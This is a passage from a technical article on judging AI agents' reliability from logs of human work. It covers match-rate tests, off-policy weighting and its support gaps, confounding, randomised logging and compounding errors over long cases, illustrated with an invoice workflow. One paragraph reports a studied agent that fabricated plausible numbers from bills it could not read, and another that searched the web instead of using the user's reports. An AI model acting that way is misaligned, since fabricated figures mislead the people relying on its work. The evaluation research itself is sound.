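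An agent in the invoice workflow might pay a random 70% of the small matching invoices and block the rest. Clerks paid 95% of these invoices and blocked 3%, so the agent would match the record 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 3% = 67.4% of the time. The prediction of 95%, which is right for an agent that copies the clerks, would be almost 28 points too high. Running the real agent on the held-out cases would show this difference, but not whether the extra blocks stopped bad payments or just annoyed suppliers.

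### When the record is the answer key

Suppose an agent handles 100 held-out invoices. The clerks dealt with 90 of them correctly, but the other 10 were duplicates, which they paid by mistake. The agent matches the record 83 times, on 75 of the correct decisions and 8 of the mistakes. In 9 of the remaining cases it does something different but equally good, such as asking the supplier for a missing reference instead of asking a colleague. It also stops 2 of the duplicate payments, and it gets 6 invoices wrong. Its true accuracy is

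match rate − copied mistakes + good departures from the record = 83% − 8% + 11% = 86%.

If only 2 of the agent's 17 departures from the log had been good, its true accuracy would have been 77%. The test gives 83% either way, and it counts paying 8 invoices twice as correct.

Some evidence on the size of these errors comes from agents that operate phones and websites, which researchers often test against recordings of people. *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) reviewed a benchmark made from recordings of people using Android apps. In one recording, the "correct" step was to swipe left, although the search results the user wanted were already on the screen. In another, the user typed in a recipe search, and the benchmark failed any agent that tapped the search bar first. Loosening the rule for matching taps raised the score of one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, from 61.2% to 71.7%,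 and correcting faulty tasks raised it to 76.5%.

Leung and colleagues looked for faulty tasks among those that three agents had all failed, so their corrections were likely to raise the scores. This method can find good steps that the benchmark marked wrong, but not mistakes that an agent copied and got credit for. Such mistakes may be fairly common, since *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate in the same benchmark's action types and screen positions at roughly 20%.

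*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls the share of tasks completed on recordings a lower bound on the true success rate, because only one recorded path counts. It mentions an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% in live tests. *UItron* (2025) also reports higher scores live than on recordings, and attributes this to the agents' freedom to explore and recover from errors. But the lower bound holds only if the recorded path is right. In a log that contains duplicate payments, the match rate can be higher than the true accuracy.

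One remedy is to accept more than one answer. For *OpenCUA* (2025), people listed several valid actions for each step, and the resulting scores correlate strongly with success on live tasks. A company could ask experienced clerks to judge a sample of held-out decisions without knowing which step was the agent's. The sample should include decisions where the agent matched the record, because those include any mistakes it copied from past work.

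#### When matching predicts success

Yang and colleagues also work out what has to be true for a match rate to predict success. Let M be the match rate, η the share of the agent's steps that are valid but differ from the record, and H the maximum number of decisions in a case. C is the largest ratio between how often the agent is in a given state at some step and how often that state occurs in the log. Then

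probability of success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

This assumes that every recorded step is valid and that the agent never reaches a state absent from the log. The formula also gives no useful number in most workflows. Suppose each case has six decisions. The opening state accounts for all first decisions but only a sixth of the logged decisions, so C is at least 6 even for an agent that behaves exactly like the clerks. With M at 95% and η at 3%, the guarantee is at most 1 − 6 × 6 × 0.02 = 28%. The formula is more useful for showing that matching can stop predicting success when there is a change in the states the agent meets or in how often it makes good choices that the record doesn't credit.

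Their experiments show the link can be weak. GPT-4o, paired with a separate model that locates items on the screen, matched 57.0% of recorded phone steps. GUI-Libra-3B, a small model trained on recordings of people, matched 57.3%. On live phone tasks, the first succeeded 42.6% of the time and the second 25.2%. The step test has only 398 samples, so each match rate could be off by about 5 points. GUI-Libra-3B may also have learned habits from the recordings that earn matches without helping it finish tasks.

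Yang and colleagues then compared versions of their own models saved during training. The match rate was a worse guide to live success for versions trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which had learned from human demonstrations. The correlation was 0.63 without the penalty and 0.89 with it.

### Choosing which cases to hold out

The choice of held-out cases determines which kinds of shift the test can reveal.

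| Held-out cases | What the test can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | Errors from having too few examples | Any shift between the log and future work |
| The most recent cases | Changes that happened before the log ended | Later changes |
| A whole department or supplier | Differences between parts of the business | Groups unlike any in the log |
| A whole process variant | Trouble with new sequences of mostly familiar steps | Steps that occur in no variant |

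A random split gives the training and test sets the same mix of periods, suppliers and people. The split should at least keep items from the same purchase document together. Some researchers make the two sets even more alike. *Complete Suffix Prediction for Recommendation via Latent Retrieval over Process Graphs* (2026) keeps only complete cases that comply with the process rules, and may adjust the split until the training cases resemble the full dataset. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a reliability test built this way would leave out both the distribution shift and the irregular cases.

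Even routine cleaning can remove many cases from a log. Weytjens and Weber's version of the purchasing log has 156,072 of the original 251,734 cases, partly because they dropped those with fewer than three events. A company that cleans its log similarly should report how many cases it removed, because the agent will still have to handle cases like them.

A chronological split needs a rule for cases that are still open at the cutoff. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025) trains on cases that finished within the first 80% of the log's time span and tests on the rest, including those already under way at the cutoff. This keeps later events out of the training data, but sorting by completion date tends to put slow cases in the test set. Pal and Bhattacharya's later cases average 6.5 events, compared with 6.3 for the earlier ones, so a little of their gap may come from a different mix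 of cases. Repeating the test with several cutoffs would show how much the result depends on the period.

Holding out a whole group of cases comes closest to testing the agent in a new setting. For process variants (complete sequences of activities), this test is less strict than it looks, because different variants often share many of their prefixes, as Pfeiffer and colleagues note. A held-out department or supplier may also be harder or easier than the others. On recordings of people using websites, GUI-Libra-8B matched 51.2% of steps in the test of new tasks, 47.9% in the test of new websites and 52.4% in the test of new domains. GPT-5, which Yang and colleagues didn't train on the recordings, scored 47.7%, 45.0% and 48.2%. Both models scored about 3 points lower on new websites than on new tasks, so the held-out websites were probably harder for reasons other than being unfamiliar to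 GUI-Libra-8B.

An analyst can separate difficulty from unfamiliarity by testing the same supplier's cases twice, once with some of that supplier's other cases in the training data and once with none. If the score falls from 92% to 85%, unfamiliarity accounts for the 7-point drop. A company with only a few departments can hold out each in turn, and should give more weight to the worst result than to the average, since the next department may resemble the one that scored worst.

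If a language-model agent was not trained on the log, the whole log can be used to test its choices. The split still matters for anything the analyst takes from the log, such as example cases in the agent's instructions or thresholds for an escalation gate. If those come from the test cases, the score will be too high because the agent has already seen some of the answers.

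## When the agent chooses actions that people did not

When an agent's choice differs from the recorded one, the log shows how the person's action turned out, but not how the agent's would have. Recent comparisons of people and agents at work suggest that this gap matters, because agents routinely act differently from people, though more in how they carry out each stage of a job than in which stages they go through.

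### Same stages, different steps

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people and four agents on 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's landing page. Three people and all four agents did each task. The agents, now several generations old, were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A language model divided the recordings into steps and matched the agents' steps with the people's, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand. People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order.

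Most of the similarity disappears at the next, finer level of detail. People made slides in PowerPoint and processed data in Excel, while agents wrote programs for nearly everything (a program-use rate of 93.8%), even design work. At this level, the agents' steps matched those of people who also used programs 34.9% of the time, but matched those of people who didn't only 7.1% of the time.

Whether a log supports an agent's actions therefore depends partly on how the analyst describes an action. "Make the slides" occurs in the log of almost any office, but "write a script that generates the slide file" may not. The coarse description is good enough if both routes fail equally often, but there is reason to doubt that they do. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, and some of their failures would seldom appear in a log of human work. One agent couldn't extract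 data from images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet. Another had trouble reading the company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports.

About a quarter of the human recordings involved AI tools. People who worked without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with one another, but only 40.3% with people who had handed a whole task to an AI tool. A recent log may therefore already mix two ways of working, and the AI-assisted part may be the better guide to how an agent will behave.

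*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on 30 desktop tasks. Its scores measure how much two sets of recordings overlap in their short sequences. For clicks and keystrokes, sighted people scored 86.2 against one another and 42.8 against an agent that used a mouse and keyboard. For methods, such as opening or editing a file, the scores were nearly equal, at 76.8 and 73.5. The agent never dragged and dropped anything and often skipped things people did along the way, such as looking for help or closing extra windows.

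The difference in sample size weakens the evidence that the agent skipped steps. The agent's recordings contained 45 distinct goals and the sighted people's contained 86, but there were 30 recordings of the agent and 240 of the people, because eight people each did 30 tasks. The larger sample would contain more distinct goals even if the agent and the people worked in the same way.

If agents do skip such steps, they may also act in ways the log doesn't cover. For example, if clerks who are unsure about an invoice always ask a colleague first, the log has no cases of an unsure clerk paying without asking.

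### Logs left by earlier agents

A log of an earlier agent's work can also be a poor guide, because agents share habits such as writing scripts but vary a good deal in how they work. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions in 143,209 recordings of coding agents into types such as searching, editing and testing. They found 60 pairs of agents that ran different models in the same software framework and whose shares of solved tasks were within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the number of actions or of test runs. When they compared two halves of a single agent's runs, only 6.4% of the comparisons differed on at least two measures.

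Agent behaviour also changes with the model version and its settings. GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions per task on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to inspect its work after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and in 66.8% at the highest. A company that upgrades the model or changes a setting therefore has a new target policy, even if the success rate stays the same.

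An agent may not even act the same way each time it attempts the same task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tested 15 agents repeatedly on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for choosing a similar mix of actions from run to run, but only 0.58 to 0.78 for taking them in a similar order.

The analyst should therefore present each state to the agent many times to estimate the probability of each step. If the agent takes a step 30% of the time, there is about a 3% chance that the step never appears in ten tries. If it takes a step 1% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the step never appears in a hundred tries.

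### Reweighting what people did

Off-policy evaluation uses outcomes instead of matches. The analyst needs a record of how each logged step turned out, such as whether a payment led to a dispute, and estimates how often things would have gone well if the agent had chosen the steps. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the probability that the logging policy takes a given step. It works as follows:

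1. Estimate π₀(a | s), the probability that the clerks take step a in state s, by counting.
2. Find π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes the same step.
3. Give each logged decision the weight π(a | s) / π₀(a | s).
4. Multiply each weight by the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and average over all n decisions.

As a formula,

estimated reliability = (1/n) × sum of [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] × outcome.

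If the agent takes a step twice as often as the clerks did, each logged example of that step counts double. With enough data, this weighting gives the right answer, provided that the clerks at least occasionally took each step the agent might take.

Suppose an automatic check in the invoice workflow has stopped an invoice. Clerks either approve it or query it with the supplier, because their software doesn't let them override the check. The agent has wider permissions and sometimes overrides the check.

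| Step | Clerks | Agent | Weight | Success rate | Contribution to the agent's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 95% | 47.5 points |
| Query | 10% | 20% | 2 | 90% | 18 points |
| Override | 0% | 30% | none | 40% | 12 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 77.5% |

The agent's true reliability in this state is 77.5%. In 1,000 logged decisions, the clerks had 855 successful approvals and 90 successful queries. Weighting converts these to 475 and 180 successes, a total of 655, so the estimate is 65.5%. The missing 12 points are the agent's successful overrides, which do not appear in the log.

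*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives a general proof that the estimate is too low by exactly the expected reward on the unsupported actions. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct this.

Whether the method errs on the safe side depends on what the analyst counts. Weighting the failures gives 25 failed approvals and 20 failed queries per 1,000 decisions, which is a failure rate of 4.5% and an implied reliability of 95.5%. Many analysts prefer self-normalised weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights (here 700) instead of by n, and gives 655/700 = 93.6%.

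| Method | Estimated reliability | What it implies about overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the successes | 65.5% | They always fail |
| Weight the failures | 95.5% | They always succeed |
| Self-normalised | 93.6% | They succeed as often as the agent's other steps |
| Truth | 77.5% | They succeed 40% of the time |

The estimates differ only because each method fills the gap in the same log differently. The first two estimates are the worst and best cases, so an analyst who knows nothing about overrides can conclude only that the reliability lies between them.

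The optimistic error does most harm when a company uses the estimates to choose an agent. Sachdeva and colleagues give the example of a good policy with an average loss of 0.1 and a bad one with an average loss of 0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions at least 60% of the time, the method may select it even with unlimited data, because it counts the loss from those actions as zero. A company that ranks agents by weighted failures could therefore favour the agent that most often takes actions people never took.

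This problem is easy to detect because the weights average 1 with full support. In the example they average 0.7, and the shortfall of 0.3 is the share of the agent's decisions that are overrides. If the analyst estimates the clerks' probabilities by counting in the same log, the average weight is exactly the share of the agent's decisions that fall in pairs the log contains, given the clerks' mix of states. Analysts should report the average weight with any weighted estimate.

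Sachdeva and colleagues also examine ways to handle the gap. A company can forbid the agent to take unsupported actions. If overrides were banned and the invoice agent spread that 30% proportionally over its other steps, its reliability would be 93.6%. This equals the self-normalised estimate, which is therefore correct for a more restricted agent than the one the company plans to deploy. But a ban would also block correct overrides. Alternatively, the analyst can extrapolate outcomes for the missing actions, or choose only among policies that seldom take them. Sachdeva and colleagues found restricting the choice of policies particularly effective, though their experiments tested learning new policies, not evaluating a fixed one.

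### Weights multiply over a case

The analysis so far treats each decision separately. To estimate how often the agent completes whole cases, the analyst has to weight each case by the product of its steps' weights. A few cases then get enormous weights, while most get weights close to zero.

The effective sample size shows how much information is left. It is roughly

effective number of cases = n / (mean squared weight).

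Suppose the weights average 1 at each step and their squares average 1.2. A modest difference between policies could produce this, such as clerks splitting 90–10 between two steps and an agent splitting about 77–23. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a 20-step case is 1.2 to the power of 20, or about 38, so a log of 1,000 cases has an effective sample size of about 26. For five-step cases, the same log would have an effective sample size of about 400. For 40-step cases, the company would need nearly 1.5 million logged cases to reach an effective sample size of 1,000.

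If the agent always takes the same step in a given state, a logged case has a weight above zero only when the clerks took the agent's step every time. If they had an 80% chance of doing so at each step, about 12 of 1,000 cases with 20 steps would have a weight above zero, and the estimate would use only those 12.

Language-model agents differ from each other far more than this. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that logging and target agents gave to the same recorded cases, and found ratios spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. When these ratios are used as weights, a single case can determine the whole estimate.

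An analyst can avoid the product by estimating the reliability of single decisions, as in the invoice example. The estimate then applies to an agent that meets the same mix of states as the clerks did, not to one whose errors lead to new states.

### Adding a prediction

Another approach is to train a model that predicts the outcome of any step, and average its predictions over the steps the agent would take. This requires no weights, but any systematic error in the predictions goes straight into the estimate. Doubly robust estimators use the log to correct the predictions:

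estimate = average predicted outcome of the agent's steps + weighted average of (actual − predicted outcome) over the logged steps.

Suppose the model predicts success rates of 94% for approving, 88% for querying and 80% for overriding. The first term is then 88.6%. Approvals did one point better than predicted and queries two points better, so the correction adds 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9 points, and the estimate is 89.5%. This removes the errors in the predictions for approving and querying. The prediction for overriding was 40 points too high, and the log contains no overrides to correct it, so the estimate is still 0.3 × 40 = 12 points too high.

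The method is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the weighting or the prediction does. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* that it is unbiased only if at least one of the two is unbiased by itself. For overrides the weighting has failed, so the estimate depends entirely on the prediction, which is extrapolated from other steps.

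Weak support is also a problem. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction becomes negligible and leaves the uncorrected prediction. Occasionally, a huge weight throws the estimate off in the opposite direction.

A log can provide evidence about a step that its users never took in a given state if a fixed rule decided when they took it. Many companies route work by such rules, for example by sending invoices above €10,000 to a manager and paying smaller ones automatically. An invoice for €9,990 has never gone to a manager, but it closely resembles one for €10,010 that has. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into an estimator and apply it to an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got coupons. They predicted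 that offering the coupons to more customers would bring in more than it cost.

However, applying the method to invoices far from the threshold requires assuming that the average difference in outcome between two steps is the same for invoices of every size. Sending a €10,010 invoice to a manager may achieve little, while sending one for €500 only wastes the manager's time. The estimate is most believable for an agent that moves the threshold slightly. It cannot be used to evaluate overrides, because the clerks never overrode a check.

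### New methods for language models

In 2026 researchers proposed several ways to evaluate a language model from old data without multiplying tiny probabilities. Liu and colleagues replace the importance weights with a simulator. They train a diffusion model to generate the environment's response to each action, such as the next web page. The new agent acts inside this simulation, and another component predicts its reward. Training uses only recordings of other agents.

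The researchers tested the simulator on text-based question answering, science experiments, household tasks and web shopping. To create agents of varying quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then ran every version on the actual tasks and compared its true rank with its estimated rank.

| Method | Mean rank correlation over six set-ups (1 = right order, −1 = reversed) |
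|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.82 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Plain weighting | −0.61 |

The older methods did this badly even though Liu and colleagues gave them the logging model's actual probabilities, which a company usually doesn't have. Even the 0.48 is partly an accident, because the computer rounded many tiny weights to zero, which produced ties.

The simulator's own result is harder to judge. Five of the six set-ups have only five points each, and for one of the household set-ups the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The task may also have been fairly easy, since anyone who knew how many random actions each version took could probably have ranked most versions correctly. A company more often has to choose between two competent agents. It also needs to know whether the reliability is 90% or 70%, which it can't learn from a correct ranking. Liu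 and colleagues acknowledge that they measure ranking and not calibration, and didn't test agents whose actions lie fully outside the data.

Xiang and colleagues keep the weights but base them on the meaning of the responses. They start with responses from an older model, rated by people, and responses from a newer model, rated only by AI judges. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then use a technique called optimal transport to weight the older responses so that, as a group, they resemble the newer ones as closely as possible. Finally, they use the weighted human ratings to correct the AI judges.

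In a test on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, they estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 4.9 percentage points. The error was 8.8 points for the doubly robust method, 15.3 for a much larger model acting as the only judge, and 41.4 for plain weighting.

These are good results for single answers from models that are now old. Applying the method to a workflow would be harder, because it assumes that the judges' errors are similar for responses that lie close together. "I have released the payment" and "I have not released the payment" are nearly the same text. Liu and colleagues avoid ready-made embeddings for this reason, because two observations that differ only in a negation can lead to entirely different results. The method also still needs support, although in meaning rather than exact wording, and an override may have no close neighbour in either.

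A more modest goal is to measure how much a new agent differs from agents whose reliability the company already knows. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) does this without running the new agent, by calculating how probable each recorded action would have been for it. Agents that assign similar probabilities to the same actions are close together on the map. For 28 pairs of models, the distances ranked the differences in actual behaviour almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95), but overstated their size by a median factor of 7.5.

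Fujikawa and colleagues also used the map to predict success. They placed 100 open-weight models on it and predicted each one's success rate on simulated household tasks from the results of the other 99. The typical error was 9 percentage points, and the correlation with the true rates was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on model size. On a set of browser tasks, model size predicted success better than the map did. The theory behind the map assumes that two agents are close and have the same support. A large distance is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the unfamiliar steps work.

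### Reasons the log doesn't record

All these methods assume that, within a given state, the clerks' choice of step had nothing to do with how the case would turn out. But clerks often know things that the log doesn't contain. Statisticians call the resulting error confounding.

Suppose 1,000 invoices are in the same state, and suppliers have phoned about 100 of them to say the amount is wrong. The log doesn't record phone calls. The clerks query those 100 and approve the other 900, of which 855 (95%) turn out well. The company wants to evaluate an agent that approves everything. Each approval gets a weight of 1/0.9, so the estimated reliability is 95%. If only 30 of the 100 queried invoices would have turned out well had the clerks approved them, the true figure is 885 in 1,000, or 88.5%.

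None of the warnings described so far would appear here. Approval has 900 examples, so the pair is well covered, and the weights average exactly 1. But if the state included the phone call, the pair "supplier has phoned, approve" would have no examples. In this sense, confounding is a coverage gap that doesn't show up because the state leaves out a relevant fact, and a longer log won't reveal it.

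A coverage gap can also make an agent look worse than it is. If clerks cancel an order only when it is already in serious trouble, the logs will mostly show cancelled orders turning out badly, and an agent that cancels earlier may do better than the estimate.

In a related problem, known as selective labels, the clerks' choice can determine whether anyone learns the outcome. If clerks pay 900 invoices and block 100 that look like duplicates, the log will eventually show which payments were mistakes, but it may never show which blocked invoices were really duplicates. Suppose 18 of the 900 payments were wrong, and an agent would pay the same 900 invoices plus 50 of the blocked ones. Its share of wrong payments could be anywhere from 1.9% (18 of 950) to 7.2% (68 of 950), depending on how many of the 50 are duplicates.

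An analyst can find unrecorded reasons with little effort by interviewing clerks about unusual decisions, and adding a "reason" field to the software helps record the reasons for future decisions. Neither step guarantees that the analyst will find every reason.

### Logging for later evaluation

Choosing at random which invoices get which step guarantees that nothing else, such as a phone call, influenced the choice. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that randomised logging removes confounding by construction. It also gives the analyst the exact probability of each step, which would otherwise have to be estimated from counts, and it can include steps that people never take.

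Randomising a small share of actions can make the reliability estimate much more accurate. Suppose the company overrides a random 3% of stopped invoices, while clerks approve 87% and query 10%. After 10,000 such invoices, the weighted estimate of the agent's reliability has no bias, and its 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Without the overrides, the estimates were off by 12 to 18 points. The overrides cause about 165 additional failures, because 300 invoices get an override that succeeds 40% of the time instead of a step that succeeds 95% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failed override costs.

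Even very rare random steps make the estimate more accurate. Douglas and colleagues derive a threshold probability above which including an action is sure to reduce the estimate's mean squared error. For an override that succeeds 40% of the time, with 1,000 logged decisions in the state, the threshold is about 0.25%.

How best to divide the randomisation depends on what the company knows in advance. If it knows neither which agent it will evaluate nor how well the steps work, Douglas and colleagues show that choosing uniformly among all the steps gives the smallest worst-case error. If it knows both, the best probability for each step is proportional to

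π(a | s) × √(success rate of step a).

For the invoice agent, this means approving 56% of the time, querying 22% and overriding 22%. While the company collected the data, 82% of invoices would turn out well, compared with 77.5% if it ran the agent. This formula applies when the analyst weights successes. If the analyst weights failures, the square root applies to the failure rate, and the best design overrides 57% of the time. That design gives a more precise estimate, but only 63% of invoices would turn out well during data collection.

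In practice, a company has rough guesses about which steps work, and even these can greatly reduce the amount of data it needs. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommendation service with 10,000 possible items and a target policy that picks among the ten best. Logging only the ten items ranked highest by noisy estimates gave the same accuracy with 1,000 observations as uniform logging did with 100,000. This works as long as the logged items are mostly the right ones. If an item that the target policy uses is left out, the missing-support bias returns.

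That simulation, like the theory, concerns single decisions with immediate outcomes. A purchase order has many steps, and a mistake may go unnoticed for months, so the gain for purchase orders could be much smaller.

Companies can also restrict live trials to steps missing from the log. Tran-The and colleagues propose this for learning a new policy, using old data for the actions it supports and exploring only the others. In the example, the company already has 1,000 decisions about approving and querying stopped invoices, so it needs live trials only for overrides. But old data can replace live trials of approvals and queries only if the clerks' choices weren't confounded, so it would be wise to randomise a few of those steps as well.

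For each randomised decision, the log should record which steps were possible, the probability of choosing each, and which version of the agent or rule made the choice. These details are easy to save at the time, and they often can't be reconstructed later, especially after a supplier has withdrawn the model.

Some steps, such as paying a large sum to an unverified account, are too dangerous to try at random. The company can instead have the agent propose such a step, then ask an experienced clerk what would happen if the agent took it. The clerk's answer is an opinion rather than an observed outcome, but it may be the only evidence available for a step that nobody has ever taken.

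## From single decisions to completed cases

A purchase can go right at nine steps and still end with the wrong supplier paid, so most organisations want to know how many whole cases an agent will complete. The quickest way to get there from a step-level estimate is to multiply. If each step goes right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then

probability of completing a case of T steps without a mistake = p^T.

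In the invoice workflow, reliability per step was 93.8% with the log's mix of decisions and 88.8% with the agent's own mix. Over ten steps, these become 53% and 30%, so a coverage gap that makes a difference of five percentage points on one decision makes a difference of 22 points on a completed case.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. If an agent's per-step accuracy is p, its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It falls to 50% after about 11 steps at 93.8% per-step accuracy, and after about 6 at 88.8%. To complete 90% of ten-step cases, the agent would need to get 99% of its steps right.

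The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent never corrects them. If mistakes are not independent, the share of flawless cases is higher when they cluster in fewer cases. For an agent that is right 93.8% of the time at each of ten steps, that share could be anywhere from 38% (no case has more than one mistake) to 93.8% (the same few cases go wrong at every step).

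Even that wide range requires accuracy measured in the agent's own cases. A log can only provide accuracy in states that clerks reached, and one wrong step may take the agent to a state they never reached. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that reliably moves one cube but fails completely when a task needs three steps in sequence. If the robot got each step right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete all three steps about 86% of the time, so independent errors alone can't explain the failure.

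### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert, have studied this problem for years. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the best-known result, a theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose an agent disagrees with the expert on a share e of decisions in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the agent's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T² × e. For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is up to 4 mistakes per case, while simple addition gives 20 × 1% = 0.2.

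The bound is tight, meaning that some agents make as many mistakes as it allows. For example, an agent might open the wrong purchase order at the first step in 20% of cases and otherwise copy the clerks exactly. A test on the log returns it to the recorded state after each step, so it makes an average of 0.2 mistakes per 20-decision case and scores 99%. When it runs on its own, it continues with the wrong order in those 20% of cases and gets all 20 steps wrong, which averages 0.2 × 20 = 4 mistakes per case.

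Ross and colleagues also describe an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction depends on the previous one, so an error persists until another error reverses it. Their formula for this example gives 1.9 mistakes over 20 steps.

| What follows a mistake | Accuracy on the log | Mistakes per 20-step case | Cases with no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is back on course at the next step | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
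| The error persists until a second one reverses it | 99% | 1.9 | 82% |
| All errors start at the first step and ruin the rest | 99% | 4 | 80% |

The number of mistakes varies twentyfold, but the share of flawless cases barely changes, because a case stops being flawless at its first mistake. What happens after that affects how much damage there is to clean up.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a general version of this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The probability that agent and expert disagree at least once in a case is the same in the expert's cases as in the agent's. The probability of any path on which they agree throughout is the product, over all steps, of the expert's probability of the step, the agent's probability of the same step, and the probability of what happens next. This product is the same whether the expert or the agent handles the case.

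This is useful to a company with a log because the whole-case match rate carries over to the agent's own work, even though the number of later mistakes doesn't. If each case either succeeds or fails, the agent's completion rate can be lower than the clerks' by at most the share of cases with a disagreement. Suppose clerks complete 95% of cases properly, and the agent would have matched every recorded step in 80% of all cases. The agent should then complete at least 75%, even if it fails every case where it departs from the record.

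The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the logged ones and that the state includes whatever influenced the clerks, such as a supplier's phone call. It also becomes useless when there are several good ways to work. If the clerks choose randomly between two equally good steps, taking one 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent does the same, their choices match on 82% of single decisions but match at every step in only 2% of 20-step cases.

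### When the quadratic growth disappears

Foster and colleagues are mainly interested in how many recorded cases an agent needs in order to learn a job. Earlier theory suggested that the number had to grow with the square of the job's length when every step counts towards the score. They prove that it grows only in proportion to length under these conditions:

- The agent trains with log loss, which penalises it for giving the recorded step a low probability. Most language models train this way.
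- The kind of model is flexible enough to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- One set of parameters covers all steps, so the agent doesn't learn a separate rule for each position in the case.
- The expert is deterministic, always taking the same step in the same state.

If success depends only on the final result, the number of cases needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same or shrank slightly as the task got longer.

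Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for any given error rate, but these results show that a suitable training method avoids producing agents like the one that opens the wrong purchase order.

An ordinary office is unlikely to meet these conditions, because clerks in the same recorded state do different things. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can return when experts act at random, although growth is linear again if a single unusual step changes the final result only slightly. A general language-model agent also may not have been trained on the company's log, in which case the theorem does not apply to it.

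A more practical safeguard is to make mistakes recoverable. Ross and colleagues show that if the agent disagrees with the expert at rate e in the states the agent itself reaches, and a wrong step adds at most u mistakes when the expert takes over afterwards, then the agent makes at most u × T × e extra mistakes on average over T steps. With u = 3, the 20-step case has at most 0.6 extra mistakes. A company can lower u by, for example, delaying payments for a day so that a clerk can still cancel them.

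Measuring e in the states the agent reaches requires running the agent. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, lets the agent act, records the expert's choice of action in each state it reaches, and adds those choices to the training data. For evaluation, a company could run the agent on a copy of its purchasing system and have clerks mark the steps they would have taken. Unlike a replay of the log, this test would include the states that the agent's mistakes create.

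### What happens to agents on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors cause further errors in language models. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn asked them to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

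Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' history, inserting wrong answers at a chosen rate. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better but were just as vulnerable to errors in them. However, versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were as accurate after a history of only errors as after a correct one.

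This benefits users of current agents, most of which reason before acting. But reasoning removes only the influence of bad examples in the model's context. If an agent has blocked the wrong invoice, the invoice stays blocked and the supplier still complains, however carefully the agent reasons afterwards.

Reliability also depends on the kind of information the agent has to carry forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of models and found that a counter stayed accurate when the model wrote it down and read it back at every step. The two results are compatible because adding one is easier than looking up and adding a two-digit number. An agent that records the invoice total after each change may therefore be more reliable than one that has to recalculate it.

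*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks of varying length. Success fell roughly as p^T in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Within long runs, though, average step accuracy dropped from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake.

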